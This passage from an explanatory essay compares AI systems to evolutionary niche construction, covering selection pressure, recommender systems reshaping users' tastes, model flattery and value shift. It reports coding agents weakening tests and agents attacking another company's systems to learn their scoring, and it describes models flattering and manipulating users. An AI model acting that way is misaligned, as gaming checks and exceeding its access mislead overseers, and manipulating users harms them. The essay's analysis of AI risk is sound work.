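The biggest difference is who is harmed by what gets built. A spider whose web attracts birds may be eaten, so selection acts on the builder. If a recommender system's users sleep badly, the system is unaffected and its owner may earn more. The closer parallel is therefore a soft-drink company, which can profit from a product that harms its customers.

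Selection also works differently in AI systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies the main selection pressure on today's strongest systems as gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's settings to improve its training score. This is closer to one animal learning than to a population evolving. Selection in the ordinary sense occurs when a developer compares finished versions and releases one, much as a farmer chooses which cassava to replant.

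AI systems also need not resemble their predecessors the way children resemble their parents, because a developer can discard a model and build the next one on a different design. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that advanced systems will design successors that may have little in common with them after one generation. It adds that people will at first decide which systems receive computing power, and therefore which lineages continue.

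The speed of correction depends on whether one means the system or its effects on users. OpenAI restored its old model within five days of starting the release, whereas Americans took 39 years to halve smoking. But withdrawing a model only removes a product, and users may not go back to how they were. On the Chinese platform, the extra night-time use fell from 13.8 per cent in the campaign week to 6.9 per cent or less as soon as the boost ended, but it had not halved again eight weeks later. On X, seven weeks without the algorithm did not measurably change users' political views.

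Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, see this difference of pace as a general problem. Developers can change a model in days, while skills, laws and social norms take weeks to years to adjust. This is a position paper, and its main examples are imagined, such as rival booking systems that fill restaurants with phantom reservations. If they are right, frequent updates could leave people adjusting to systems that have already been replaced.

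### Easier inputs and avoided tasks

People often build things to make their surroundings easier to cope with. Clothing reduces the work the body must do to keep warm, and it counts as adaptation because the wearer stays warm. A recommender system that narrows its users' tastes also makes its task easier, because their choices become easier to predict, but its score can rise without anyone finding anything better to watch. Whether making a task easier counts as adaptation therefore depends on a goal that one can check separately from the score.

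A coding agent can write clear documentation, which helps its successors do the same work with fewer mistakes, or it can weaken the tests, which only makes the work look finished. In August 2026 the evaluator METR reported that OpenAI agents had attacked another company's systems during a test, apparently to learn how the test scored them.

Carroll and colleagues propose a way to estimate how much of a recommender's apparent success comes from changing users' tastes. They add up how much users like the chosen items with their current tastes, then subtract how much users would have liked the same items with undisturbed tastes. Suppose someone watches ten videos and values each at 8, but would have valued each at 5 after a period of random recommendations. The difference is 10 × (8 − 5) = 30, so the changed taste accounts for 30 of the 80 points. The measure doesn't distinguish harmful changes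 from welcome ones, such as learning to enjoy jazz, and Carroll and colleagues accept that it will sometimes penalise harmless systems.

People face the same difficulty in judging the sugar-filled city, which rates well on pleasure but badly on health. But an AI system's developer has written down a score, so outsiders can at least ask what the score leaves out.

### The case against the comparison

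A critic could say that niche construction adds nothing here except a misleading picture of AI systems as creatures looking after themselves. People chose to reward GPT-4o for thumbs-up ratings, released it despite the testers' doubts, and then withdrew it. A human population cannot return to its earlier genes in the same way. On this view, harmful feedback is a product fault, and the remedy is better testing and liability rather than evolutionary theory.

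This argument is right about responsibility and fits the flattery case well, but it fits less well where developers have little reason to use their control. Cheng and colleagues point out that users prefer flattering models, so a company that removes the flattery may lose users to a rival. Developers also have to notice a fault before they can correct it. The fault OpenAI noticed was extreme, and slower changes could escape attention, as tobacco's harms did. And developers can't recall a model once others have downloaded copies.

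Control also depends on having a fixed standard to judge the system by. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that AI systems may shift the values people use to evaluate them, and calls this "performative target shift". Großmann doesn't measure this effect, but Kirk and colleagues' trial gives a small sign of it. After four weeks of conversations, participants' beliefs about whether AI is conscious had shifted, and those with the warmer versions were more inclined to see the AI as a friend than as a tool. If a developer then asked them whether the chatbot was behaving well, they would be judging it by standards it had helped to form.
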